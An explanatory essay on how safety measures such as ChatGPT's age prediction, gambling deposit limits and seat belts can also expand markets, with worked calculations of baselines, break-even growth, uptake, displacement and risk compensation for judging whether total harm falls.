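# When safety measures double as market expansion for AI products

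## How a safety measure can open a market

In January 2026 OpenAI began using *age prediction* on consumer ChatGPT accounts. This software estimates from account data and behaviour whether a user is under 18. If an account looks like a teenager's, ChatGPT restricts sensitive content on it. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) presents this as protection for teenagers, but the paragraph describing their safeguards adds that it also "enables us to treat adults like adults". OpenAI had a new product planned for those adults, an "adult mode" that its head of applications, Fidji Simo, had said a month earlier she expected in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Star's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026). The company later shelved it.

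The same software would keep some material away from teenagers and give OpenAI grounds for offering it to everyone else. Betting companies, cigarette makers and social media firms have all had measures like this. They are hard to judge because a measure can make teenagers safer while also helping the company sell something riskier, and whether it reduces harm overall depends on which effect is larger.

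### What makes a safety measure enabling

An *enabling safety measure* is a protection that a new, riskier or wider commercial offering depends on, or that a company uses to justify it. The *offering* is the product or feature that the measure helps the company sell, or the customer group it helps the company reach. In the ChatGPT case, the measure is age prediction and the offering is adult content.

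A quick way to recognise a safety measure that opens a market is to ask whether the company could defend the product without it. OpenAI, for example, would struggle to defend an adult mode to parents or a regulator if it couldn't tell teenagers from adults.

*AI Safety* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024) describes an extreme version. A rock climber who is bound to fall asks for chalk when she is four feet off the ground. The chalk helps her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so a fall that would have broken a few bones may now kill her. The argument needs three assumptions: she will fall, a higher fall is worse, and chalk leads to a higher fall. The paper then replaces the climber with an increasingly powerful AI system. If the system is bound to fail, safety work that postpones its first failure makes that failure worse.

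The example shows how a safety aid can raise the stakes, but it is too bleak a guide to ordinary products, because the chalk protects nobody. A deposit limit on a betting site may well stop some customers from losing their rent money, whatever else it does for the company. Cappelen and his co-authors also exempt many everyday precautions, such as sterilising surgical instruments or locking the front door, since a sterile scalpel does not become more dangerous over time. They concede in a footnote that the distinction is not always clear. Maintenance checklists may have contributed to larger aircraft, which have worse crashes. Yet hardly anyone thinks air travel was a mistake, so an enabling measure can be well worth having.

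One case illustrates two other things that resemble enabling measures. In July 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Los Angeles District Attorney took action against NGL, an anonymous messaging app whose makers marketed it to teenagers as a safe space. NGL advertised "world class AI content moderation" against bullying. They alleged that this claim was false and that users had reported rampant bullying and threats. NGL and two of its founders settled, agreeing to pay $5 million and to stop offering the app to anyone under 18.

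That ban is purely restrictive, since it takes customers away from NGL and opens no market in exchange. If the regulators are right, the moderation NGL advertised was a safety claim with no working measure behind it. A false claim can open a market as well as a real protection can, at least until somebody exposes it. After that, there is no protection left to weigh, whereas an enabling measure does protect some people and the argument is about what comes with it. Some cases in between are less clear, such as companies presenting advances in what their models can do as progress in safety, by reporting safety scores that rise along with general ability. *Safetywashing* (2024) includes this practice in its use of the term.

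### Four routes from safety to sales

The most direct way a safety measure can open a market is by sorting customers. A company that cannot tell its customers apart needs one rule that suits the most vulnerable of them. Once it can tell them apart, it can relax the rule for the rest. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), wrote that the company first had to separate under-18s from adults, and that adults who asked for flirtatious talk should then get it but teenagers should not. Age prediction is only a guess, so companies often back it with *age verification*, which checks age with evidence such as an identity document or a selfie.

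Safety also sells products by reassuring customers, who avoid things they think are dangerous. Carlsmith (2022) observes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that if nobody could build planes that reliably stayed in the air, people would not fly, rather than constantly dying in crashes. By the same reasoning, making planes safer brings in passengers. Kahn (2025) reported in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* that customers in finance and health care pushed the software company Salesforce towards Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, because they felt Claude was more secure than its competitors.

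It is hard to tell how much of the growth in AI use comes from reassurance. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) credit successful safety work with increasing AI use worldwide. They note that models now reject more than 97 percent of harmful requests, while the earliest models rejected almost none. But models also became far more capable over the same years, and Kahn says Claude won its business customers largely because it performed better at tasks such as coding.

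A safety measure can also open a market, or keep one open, by satisfying regulators or persuading them to hold off. The company may then sell nothing new but keep sales that a stricter law would have taken away. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri, 2025) describes the British government's first voluntary agreement with the tobacco industry, in 1972, under which cigarette packs were to carry "health hints" such as "leave a long stub". Britain did not make health warnings compulsory until 1991. A planning document from 1989 shows that the companies knew such agreements did not work, and the paper concludes that the companies promoted the agreements partly to prevent effective regulation.

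The remaining route is to reach a group that the company could not comfortably serve before, often because a parent or school decides for the group. Protections are a good way to persuade those decision-makers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a version for ages 13 to 17 that combines stricter content rules, break reminders and parental controls with quizzes and a study mode. ChatGPT was already open to people aged 13 and over, so the launch did more to make teenagers' use of it acceptable than to give them access.

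These routes overlap in practice. The age prediction that was supposed to make adult content possible also places users in ChatGPT for Teens.

### Why a commercial motive settles nothing

Many good protections also make money for the companies that adopt them, so profit doesn't prove that a company's safety talk is a cover. Online shops encrypt card details because few people would otherwise type a card number into a web page. The encryption makes an enormous number of sales possible and also benefits shoppers.

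Seat belts are also a selling point for cars, and there are decades of data on their safety effects. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the US road safety agency's estimate that belts have saved over 8,900 lives a year over the past four decades. Academic estimates have been more modest. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav (2003) compared belt use and road deaths across US jurisdictions and found that belts reduce deaths, but by significantly less than the agency assumed at the time. In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson, Liang and Sabia added 22 years of data and used newer statistical methods. They found that stricter laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, are associated with 5 to 9 percent fewer deaths among vehicle occupants.

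Cohen and Einav also looked for *risk compensation*, which means taking more risk because one feels better protected. If drivers wearing belts drove faster, for example, they might put pedestrians in more danger. They found no significant support for this effect. The car industry opposed the federal requirement to fit belts. Whether a company supports or opposes a safety measure is a poor guide to the measure's value.

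Companies might respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk, even where drivers do not. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models AI laboratories that race each other and choose how much of their computing power to put into research, while the share that goes to safety stays fixed. When safety work becomes more productive, the labs speed up, which offsets 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain, so most of the gain remains. Nobody has measured this effect in real laboratories, but the model shows why a safeguard's benefit can depend on how its owner responds to it as well as on its quality.

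### Whether total harm falls

A safety measure should be judged by whether it reduces the total harm to people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns AI researchers that improving one facet of a system's safety often does not reduce the overall risk, and that work meant to improve safety can accidentally increase that risk. The same is true of much more ordinary products.

Suppose a betting site gives its customers a tool for limiting their deposits and advertises it widely. The average bet may then do less damage. The average damage from one use of a product, such as a bet, a cigarette or a chatbot session, is its *harm per use*. *Total harm* also depends on how many people use the product and how much each of them uses it. If the advertising attracts new customers, or existing customers relax and bet more often, total harm can rise even as harm per use falls. *Break-even growth*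 is the increase in use that exactly offsets the fall in harm per use.

A safety tool's effect depends heavily on *uptake*, the share of users who turn it on or receive it automatically. A deposit limit that hardly anyone sets will barely change the average bet, though the operator can still mention it in every advertisement.

*Displacement* is the movement of users between the offering and other suppliers, which can reduce or increase harm. A gambler who leaves an unlicensed site for a regulated one may be safer, but one who is blocked by a limit may look for a site without limits. The *net harm* is the harm from the offering minus the harm that people avoid elsewhere.

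These quantities mean little without a *baseline*, the situation the measure is compared with. The baseline might be the same product without the safeguard, or no product at all. Companies that run online services can often observe part of the difference directly by keeping a *holdout*, a randomly chosen group of users who do not yet receive a change.

### Why gambling, tobacco and online platforms

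Gambling offers a precedent, because gambling companies have for years promoted protective tools alongside their bets under the name "responsible gambling". Laws have also combined protection with market expansion. *The Lancet Public Health Commission on gambling* (Wardle, Degenhardt and colleagues, 2024) examined new gambling legislation in 80 jurisdictions between 2018 and 2023. The legislation mainly legalised online gambling, and a third of the jurisdictions gave a health-related reason for it.

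The same commission explains why an industry's own safeguards need outside checking. Self-regulation works best when private profit and the public interest align, and effective control of gambling harm would cut profits. An enabling measure is somewhat different because the company profits from having the safeguard, which gives it a reason to build one. But once customers and regulators are satisfied, the company may have no further reason to make the safeguard work well.

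For tobacco, researchers have a rarer kind of evidence, the companies' internal documents. They began publishing work on these documents in 1995, and can compare what the companies told the public with what they told each other. Gilmore and her co-authors argue that the lesson applies to other industries, because the conflict is between a company's profits and the public interest, and the product determines only the scale of the harm. They may be right about the incentive, but that does not show what any particular company intends. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* uses tobacco as a comparison for AI, but expressly declines to suggest that AI companies share the tobacco companies' motives.

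Online platforms operate the most like AI companies of the three. They can change a product after launch, they often have to guess who their users are, and they hold most of the data that an outsider would need to check a safeguard.

AI differs from all three in ways that affect how we should weigh harms and benefits. One difference is that AI is useful for many things. A drop in smoking is nearly always good, but when a clumsy safeguard drives people away from a chatbot, some of them lose help with their homework or code. Counting only harms would miss that loss.

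AI safeguards also develop faster than seat belts did. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, the United States required belts in new cars from 1968, and in 1984 a poll still found that 65 percent of Americans opposed laws requiring people to wear them. OpenAI went from describing its plans for age prediction to launching ChatGPT for Teens in eleven months. At that pace, a careful study of an AI safeguard can easily come out after the company has replaced the product.

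AI products can also harm people who never chose to use them. Smoking and gambling hurt families and bystanders too, but the user bears much of the damage. With AI, a safe and satisfied user can run a scam or a cyberattack against strangers, and individuals cannot opt out of the effects on society at large. Checking that the user is an adult does not protect those strangers, so any accurate estimate of harm per use has to include the harm to them.

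## Choosing what to compare the measure with

A company that pairs a safety measure with a new offering could instead have launched only the measure, only the offering, or neither. Each of these is a possible baseline, and the choice can greatly change the result of the comparison.

A hypothetical company has a chatbot with a million users, including some teenagers who have lied about their age. The company wants to add a romantic companion mode. It also builds software that detects teenagers and keeps them away from sexual and violent material. The table shows how many users would be seriously harmed in a year in each case.

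| | No companion mode | Companion mode |
|---|---|---|
| No age detection | Neither: 100 | Offering only: 300 |
| Age detection | Measure only: 60 | Both: 170 |

The company launches age detection and the companion mode together, and 170 people a year are harmed. It can truthfully announce that age detection prevents 130 cases a year, because without it the companion mode would harm 300 people. A critic can also truthfully reply that 100 people a year were harmed before the launch, so the package has added 70 cases. A regulator who could have required age detection without allowing the companion mode would compare the 170 cases with the 60 expected under age detection alone, a difference of 110.

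The right baseline is what would have happened without the measure. That is 300 if the company would have launched the companion mode anyway, and 100 if it would have left the chatbot alone. The 60 matters to anyone who can get the protection by itself, for example by passing a law.

Often nobody knows for certain what the company would have done without the package, but we can calculate how likely an unprotected launch must have been for the package to reduce expected harm. Let p be the chance that the company would have launched the companion mode unprotected, and suppose that otherwise it would have changed nothing. Expected harm without the package is then 100 + 200p, which exceeds the 170 expected with it only if p is above 35 percent. If the company would otherwise have introduced age detection alone, expected harm without the package is 60 + 240p, and the threshold rises to about 46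 percent.

### Finding out whether the offering depends on the measure

The more an offering depends on its safety measure, the lower p is. Company statements are the easiest evidence to find. In October 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI would allow "erotica for verified adults" as it rolled out "age-gating more fully". The quotation comes from *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), a hostile press release by the office of California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. The trade news site IT Brief UK later reported that adult mode would launch only if age prediction proved accurate enough.

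Such statements prove that a company used the measure to justify the offering, but not that it would have held back if the measure had failed, since announcing a condition requires no sacrifice until the condition blocks something the company wants to do. A company gives much stronger evidence that it would hold back if it publishes the accuracy it requires, misses the target and then delays the launch.

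The order of launches is weaker evidence than it looks. Altman originally promised erotica for December 2025. By then, the launch had slipped to 2026 and OpenAI was still testing age prediction, according to WDBO's *ChatGPT's 'adult mode' is expected to debut in 2026*. OpenAI may have delayed the product until the safeguard was ready, but products run late for many reasons. The order is more informative when the product comes first. If a company sells something for a year before adding a safeguard, it didn't need the safeguard to start selling, although it may need it to keep regulators from stepping in.

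Access conditions, meaning what a customer has to do to use the product, show which safeguard it relies on, which may not be the one announced. Altman promised erotica to *verified* adults, and OpenAI verifies age with a selfie. A mode that required a selfie from everybody could work without age prediction. Prediction could spare most adults the selfie, which would probably bring in more customers. Access conditions cannot show whether the company would have settled for a weaker safeguard, such as a box to tick.

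Internal documents can give the most direct evidence of why a company adopted a safeguard. A launch memo might list the safeguard as a requirement, or a forecast might compare revenue with and without it. Researchers have used tobacco companies' files this way, but outsiders rarely see such documents except through leaks and lawsuits. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that at least eight US states are suing OpenAI, alleging that it misled people about its safety testing while pursuing profit. OpenAI responds that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. The allegations are unproven, but the cases could make internal documents public.

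Even then, lawyers tend to quote the most damaging lines, which may reflect one executive's opinion rather than a company decision. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Scott Alexander quotes a New Yorker account of a 2017 presentation to OpenAI's executives about avoiding an AI arms race. The adviser who gave it recalled that the company's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how OpenAI would raise more money and win. One man's memory of a meeting nine years earlier is some evidence of Brockman's priorities, but little evidence of why OpenAI later launched any particular product.

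Sometimes a company cancels either the safety measure or the offering it accompanies, which is the closest thing to an experiment. OpenAI shelved adult mode and kept age prediction, so the measure could survive without the offering. But to learn whether the offering could have survived without the measure, we would need to see whether a company that lost its safeguard, perhaps because a court forbade it, also dropped the offering. Cancellations are also hard to interpret, because a new law or lawsuit may keep a safeguard in place after its original commercial purpose has disappeared.

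### "We would have launched anyway"

A company that makes this claim is asking for the baseline most favorable to it, the 300 in the table. Sometimes that baseline is justified. The company may have set a launch date and a budget before anyone proposed the safeguard, or it may already sell the unprotected version in another country. Dated plans and earlier launches are good evidence. A statement the company makes after the launch, when it is defending the product, is much weaker evidence.

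The claim also conflicts with the usual argument for an enabling measure. If age detection makes the companion mode possible, there would have been no unprotected companion mode without it, so the company cannot take credit for preventing the 130 extra cases.

A regulator that can block an unprotected launch should not accept 300 as the baseline, even if the company really would go ahead with one. The 300 cases would happen only if the company chose to launch without protection and the regulator let it. Accepting that baseline would reward recklessness, because a company's safeguard would look better if the company were prepared to sell a more harmful product without it.

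### "Competitors already sell it"

When Altman announced the plan for erotica, Elon Musk's xAI had already introduced more sexually explicit chatbots, as Nolan reported in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (2025). If everyone who used the new mode would otherwise have used an equally harmful rival, launching it would add no harm, and it would reduce harm if the rival were worse.

This is a claim about displacement, so it needs evidence that customers would have gone elsewhere, such as data on switching or a holdout experiment. The existence of a rival product doesn't show this. Fortune reports that the states suing OpenAI say ChatGPT has nearly half of the American chatbot market. When a product that large adds a feature that smaller competitors already offer, many of the people it reaches were probably not using the competitors' version.

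AI developers make the same argument about much more dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon. They usually express it as *marginal risk*, how much a new model changes the risk from some baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), a policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks took competitors' models into account in this way.

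OpenAI's version, from April 2025, applies if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could adjust its own requirements, but only after confirming that the situation had changed and publicly acknowledging the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI has since begun rewriting the framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

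Meeting the conditions is difficult. A company would need to know how capable the rival's model is and how well its safeguards work, and rivals don't fully disclose either. Williams and colleagues also require that people who want to misuse a model know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that a new model adds minimal risk if it merely repeats what is already cheap and easy to get, but it also finds that most evaluations don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

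The argument is even weaker for accidental harm. Bad health advice and damage to users' mental health are likely to grow with the number of people exposed, so a second company that lowers its protections will probably cause more of both. Williams and her co-authors add that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more people.

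A baseline that includes competitors' products also changes as they release new ones, so each new product may look only slightly worse than what is already on sale while total harm keeps rising. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this problem and finds that AI developers do not consistently say whether their baseline includes existing AI models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that companies could go further and count the systems they *expect* competitors to release. Each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

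One solution is to fix the baseline at a date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does this for one of its thresholds on biological and chemical weapons, using a world that has only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline. A fixed baseline can reveal harm that builds up slowly. But over time it describes a world nobody can return to, so it becomes less useful for measuring the effect of one more launch. A company that wants to use its competitors as a baseline should therefore also report the comparison with a fixed date.

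### Whether motive matters

Some people think only results count. A safeguard protects a teenager just as well if the company built it to make money, and a measure that earns money is more likely to survive budget cuts.

Commercial interest can also help safeguards spread. In August 2026, Meta accepted stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement. Fortune reports that it then quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. A company that has to pay for a safeguard would naturally want its rivals to pay for it too.

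Others see that motive as a warning sign. They expect a company that wants a safeguard mainly for the sales to make it just good enough to satisfy buyers, measure whatever looks best, and quietly drop it when it no longer helps sales.

In practice, outsiders are bad at reading motives. Bauer-Kahan's office stressed that Altman announced erotica less than 24 hours after California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required guardrails for minors using companion chatbots. The timing looks bad, but we can't tell from it when or why OpenAI made the decision.

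Alexander argues that AI companies' warnings about their own technology are not a marketing trick. He points out that experts outside the companies are just as worried, and that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. This is good evidence that Amodei is sincere. But Alexander also describes how Amodei led a safety faction at OpenAI that usually lost to Brockman's business faction, so a company can employ sincere people and still overrule them. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, calls Amodei's recent proposals "relatively toothless" and sees no substantive sign that Anthropic is reining in its development. This criticism is about Anthropic's actions, so it could be right even if Amodei is sincere.

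It is more useful to check whether safeguards with a commercial purpose turn out weak, badly measured or short-lived. Some are weak. The British tobacco industry's "health hints" are an old example, and in October 2026 the watchdog Common Sense Media said that some protections in ChatGPT for Teens do not work as intended. But a weak safeguard is only consistent with a commercial motive and does not prove one, because recognising a vulnerable user from a conversation is hard and even a charity would sometimes get it wrong.

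The evidence on selective measurement comes mainly from work on safetywashing, the practice of passing off gains in ability as gains in safety. Suppose the company with the companion mode reports that its chatbot has become much better at noticing users in distress. The improvement may come entirely from a more capable model, which is also better at keeping lonely people talking. The distress score would be accurate, but it would leave out this second change. *Safetywashing* advises developers to claim better safety only when they have made "differential progress", meaning that safety has improved by more than the general gain in ability would explain.

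Safetywashing doesn't require bad faith. The same paper describes "safety by association", in which people treat research as relevant to safety because a safety team or a famous safety researcher released it. Those involved may believe the label. Companies also have a lot of influence over what "safety" means. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examines how AI companies use public documents to define safety and establish their own authority over it. A company that writes the definition can easily leave out the harms on which it does badly, whether or not it means to. Motive is therefore a poor guide to which measurements to trust, so outsiders should check the flattering ones from every company.

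The prediction about withdrawal has better support. In Fortune (2026), a scholar of corporate sustainability compares companies that oversell AI with those that once oversold their environmental record. One example is Allbirds, a shoe company known for sustainability. Its shares rose 600 percent after it announced a vague move into AI, and it now plans to give up its legal status as a public benefit corporation.

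The largest AI companies have weakened key safety commitments as their models have grown more powerful, according to a Future of Life Institute report covered in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* finds that when a commitment conflicts with releasing a model, companies seem to choose the release. Some reported retreats are uncertain. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

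In February 2026 Anthropic openly dropped its pledge to pause development if its safety work fell too far behind. Semafor reported that an executive argued unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic did not lower any protections already in place.

The pause pledge could only have reduced Anthropic's sales. An enabling measure increases sales, so it is reasonable to expect profit to keep it in place, at least for as long as the product needs it. But the company can still weaken it. Few parents who choose a chatbot for its age detection will learn how many teenagers it misses, so if too many adults complain, the company can loosen the detector and keep the sales.

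## Calculating whether total harm falls

The companion-mode example came with the number of people harmed already filled in. A real company or regulator has to estimate such numbers, usually before the launch. A good place to start is an identity from two drug policy researchers, Robert MacCoun and Peter Reuter:

total harm = harm per use × use per person × number of users

The identity appears in *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a chapter of a 2001 US Institute of Medicine report on how to judge tobacco products that might be less harmful than ordinary cigarettes. MacCoun and Reuter call the second factor intensity and the third prevalence.

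If a betting site has 10,000 customers who each place 200 bets a year, and one bet in 2,000 pushes somebody into serious debt, the site causes 1,000 cases of serious debt a year. Halving the number of customers, the bets per customer or the risk per bet would halve the total.

The number of users is the easiest factor to count, but it can mislead on its own. *Setting Goals for Drug Policy* (Caulkins and Reuter, 1997) reports that the number of Americans who said in household surveys that they used cocaine fell sharply, while emergency room cases involving the drug rose dramatically. Fewer than 4 percent of past-year cocaine users said they had sought emergency help for their drug use, so a large number of casual users could quit while a much smaller group suffered more harm.

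### Harm per use and total harm

In *Psychology of Harm Reduction*, MacCoun (1996) treats lowering the average harm per use and lowering total harm as separate goals, and warns that some well-meant measures might increase total harm.

The National Academies chapter describes several ways a less harmful product can increase use. People who stayed away because of the danger may start, people who would have quit may continue, and people who had quit may return. Existing users may also use the product more. On the betting site, a customer who was about to close an account might set a deposit limit instead.

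Critics of safer drugs and cigarettes often say that these products "send the wrong message". According to *Toward a psychology of harm reduction* (1998), this objection is partly symbolic, but it also reflects a real trade-off between making an activity safer and discouraging people from doing it. The symbolic part is a matter of values, but the rest is a prediction about how much use will grow, and we can calculate how much growth would keep total harm from falling.

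### Break-even growth

Let r be the fraction by which a safety measure reduces harm per use, and g the fraction by which total use grows because of the measure and whatever comes with it. Total harm is then (1 + g)(1 − r) times what it was before. It falls only if

(1 + g)(1 − r) < 1, which means g < r/(1 − r).

The right-hand side is the break-even growth.

| Fall in harm per use | Break-even growth |
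|---|---|
| 10 percent | 11 percent |
| 30 percent | 43 percent |
| 50 percent | 100 percent |
| 90 percent | 900 percent |

If a safety measure cuts the risk per user by a small percentage, a only slightly larger percentage increase in use will cancel the benefit, but a very large cut is hard to cancel. Lynn Kozlowski and other tobacco researchers have called the point where the two balance the "risk/use equilibrium". If use grows past that point, public health gets worse even though each user is safer.

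*Permissive nicotine regulation as a complement to traditional tobacco control* makes a similar calculation for nicotine, multiplying the share of adults who use a product by its risk relative to cigarettes. If 20 percent of adults smoke, the burden of harm is 0.2. If nobody smoked but every adult was addicted to an inhaled nicotine product with a tenth of the risk, the burden would be 0.1, half as much.

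That result depends on smoking already being common. After a 90 percent cut in risk, use would have to grow more than tenfold for total harm to rise, but a product that a fifth of adults already use can grow fivefold at most. A chatbot feature that one percent of people use could grow a hundredfold, so the same cut in risk wouldn't guarantee that total harm falls.

The change in total harm also depends on who the new users are. If their bets do half as much harm as the average bet, 10 percent growth adds only 5 percent to the harm. If they are unusually vulnerable, it adds more than 10 percent. Low-risk users can still cause much of the harm when there are enough of them. The National Academies chapter cites research finding that light drinkers account for almost half the damage from alcohol.

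*Harm Reduction* (Cawley and Dragone, 2023) models what happens when a less harmful substitute for an addictive product comes on sale. In the model, people who used neither product and take up the substitute always end up in worse health, because the substitute still does some harm. Any reduction in total harm therefore has to come from people who were already using the original. Early measurements can also mislead, because a person in the model may use more of the original product at first and still give it up later. A growth figure from the first three months may overstate or understate growth by the third year.

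### Most safeguards do not reach everyone

The r in the formula is the average reduction in harm across all use, including use by people who don't use the safeguard. A first estimate of r is the share of users who adopt the safeguard multiplied by the reduction in harm from their use. If 2 percent of the betting site's customers set a deposit limit, and the limit reduces the harm from their bets by 30 percent, then r is 2 percent × 30 percent, or 0.6 percent. The break-even growth is also about 0.6 percent, which almost any successful advertising campaign would exceed.

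If the company turned the limit on by default and 90 percent of customers kept it, r could reach 27 percent and the break-even growth 37 percent. This assumes the limit works as well for people who simply left it on as for people who chose it.

Multiplying uptake by effect gives the wrong answer when the people who opt in suffer more or less harm than average. The calculation should instead use the share of *harm* that the safeguard reaches. If the 2 percent who set limits are heavy gamblers who suffer 20 percent of the harm, r rises to 6 percent. If they are careful people who suffer almost none of it, r is close to zero.

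The estimate of the effect can be wrong for a similar reason. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely than others to buy cars with airbags and antilock brakes. Such drivers have fewer serious accidents anyway, so a simple comparison would attribute the effect of their caution to the equipment. Customers who set deposit limits may likewise differ from those who don't. The company can avoid both problems with a holdout, as long as it counts the customers who ignored the offer along with those who accepted it.

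### Adding a riskier offering

So far the company has only made its existing product safer. Now say the betting site introduces automatic spending limits that reduce harm per bet by 30 percent, and uses them to win approval for in-play betting, which lets customers bet again and again while a match is going on. Let s be the share of all bets that are now in-play, and k the harm from an in-play bet compared with an ordinary bet under the same limits. The average harm per bet is multiplied by 1 − s + sk, so total harm becomes

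(1 + g)(1 − r)(1 − s + sk)

times the original. The table starts from the site's 1,000 cases of serious debt and assumes that in-play bets make up a tenth of the total.

| | Cases a year |
|---|---|
| Before the change | 1,000 |
| Limits, no growth | 700 |
| Limits, 10 percent more bets | 770 |
| The same, with in-play bets 3 times as harmful | 924 |
| The same, with in-play bets 5 times as harmful | 1,078 |

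In the last row, total harm rises even though nine out of ten bets are ordinary bets that are each 30 percent safer than before. In-play betting cancels the benefit of the limits once it is about four times as harmful as ordinary betting.

Nobody will know k precisely before the launch, and an analyst might reasonably put it anywhere between 3 and 5. Judging whether in-play betting is likely to be more than four times as harmful is easier than guessing an exact figure, so publishing the break-even value with the estimate helps. If the regulator could have required the limits alone, the baseline is 700 cases, and even 924 would be an increase of about a third.

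The formula also assumes that the limits work equally well on in-play bets, which may be optimistic. A weekly limit could easily work better for someone who bets on Saturdays than for someone who bets every two minutes. If the limits had no effect on in-play bets, and each in-play bet did three times as much harm as an ordinary bet did before the limits, the total would be 1,023 cases instead of 924.

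### Displacement

Some of the site's new bets may come from other suppliers, and the harm they would have caused there should come off the total.

In the worst row of the table, bets have grown by 10 percent and there are 1,078 cases. If half of the added bets moved from an unlicensed site where each bet did twice the original harm, that site would lose bets that would have caused 100 cases. The net figure would be 978, slightly below the original total.

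The same product now gets a different verdict. In this example, the package leaves total harm unchanged if 39 percent of the new bets came from the unlicensed site. A survey asking new customers where they used to bet would give some idea of the actual share, although people who already had an account elsewhere may have kept both accounts.

Displacement can also increase harm, for example when an age check sends people to a website without one. Suppose the spending limits annoy customers so much that 10 percent of the original bets move to the unlicensed site, and that there is no in-play betting. The company's own total falls to 630 cases, which it can report as a 37 percent reduction. But the bets that moved now cause 200 cases, so the true reduction is 17 percent. If more than about 23 percent of bets moved, the limits would do more harm than good, yet the company's records would show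 its best results so far because they exclude the customers who left.

### Do people take back the safety?

Risk compensation could undo a safety gain even if the product attracts no new users. The best-known argument for it comes from the economist Sam Peltzman, who studied the safety rules that the United States imposed on carmakers in the 1960s. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he argued that drivers took more risks because the rules had made accidents less harmful to them. He concluded that extra deaths among people outside the car, such as pedestrians, offset the lives saved inside it.

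Winston and his co-authors explain that drivers want to be safe but also want to arrive quickly, and they trade one for the other. An airbag makes speed less dangerous. A driver can stay at the same speed and keep all the extra safety, drive faster until the extra safety is gone, or settle somewhere in between. The driver could even end up less safe than before. We can't tell from theory which of these will happen.

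Later research mostly found that drivers offset part of the safety gain by taking more risks. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the engineering benefits of the safety devices far outweighed it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's own model with richer data and found little or no offset. The National Academies chapter concludes that drivers in safer cars do speed more, but that deaths and injuries still fall. It also quotes MacCoun's 1998 review of risky behaviour more generally, which found that people usually take only slightly more risk when they are protected.

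Winston and colleagues were more pessimistic. They followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996 and found that neither airbags nor antilock brakes had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. They took this as a sign that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips. But their best estimate was that airbags reduced the chance of an evident injury by about 20 percent, with a standard error of 25 percent. The data are compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or some harm. Engineers had predicted that early airbags would reduce injuries by 20 percent, so the result is also consistent with drivers not changing their behavior.

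How much people compensate seems to depend on whether they notice the protection. The traffic safety researcher Leonard Evans, whom the National Academies chapter quotes, found no measurable response to safety measures that are largely invisible to the user. A Scottish scheme gave pubs glasses that didn't shatter into sharp pieces, which seems unlikely to have led anyone to start more fights. Racing drivers, however, know what protects them and have good reason to go faster. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* cites a 2010 study of NASCAR, the American stock car series, after it made head-and-neck restraints compulsory. The restraints almost eliminated serious injuries, but accidents per race increased.

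Enabling measures need extra care because a company that uses a safeguard to sell something wants people to notice it, and advertising can reassure people who don't have the protection. *Impact of Male Circumcision on the HIV Epidemic in Papua New Guinea* models this problem. Circumcision lowers a man's risk of catching HIV, and a programme reaching 30 percent of the men without any foreskin cut would prevent an estimated 11,200 infections over two decades. If condom use among the newly circumcised men fell by ten percentage points, the programme would lose only about a tenth of that benefit. But many other men in the country have different kinds of foreskin cut. If they also felt protected, and condom use fell by 10 percent among all men with cuts, there would be 4,120 more infections than without the programme.

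The betting site with 2 percent uptake has the same weakness. The other 98 percent of customers also see the advertisements for deposit limits. If the advertisements make them feel safe enough to bet one percent more, the extra bets do more harm than the limits prevent.

Evans, on his website Science Serving Society, accounts for behaviour with a number, f, which is 0 if people don't change their behaviour and −1 if their changes cancel the whole safety gain. Multiplying the expected reduction by 1 + f gives the actual reduction. If changes in customers' behaviour cancel a third of a 30 percent reduction, r is 20 percent and the break-even growth drops from 43 to 25 percent. Evans dislikes the term "risk compensation" because it implies a reason for the change in behaviour, when usually we only know that behaviour changed.

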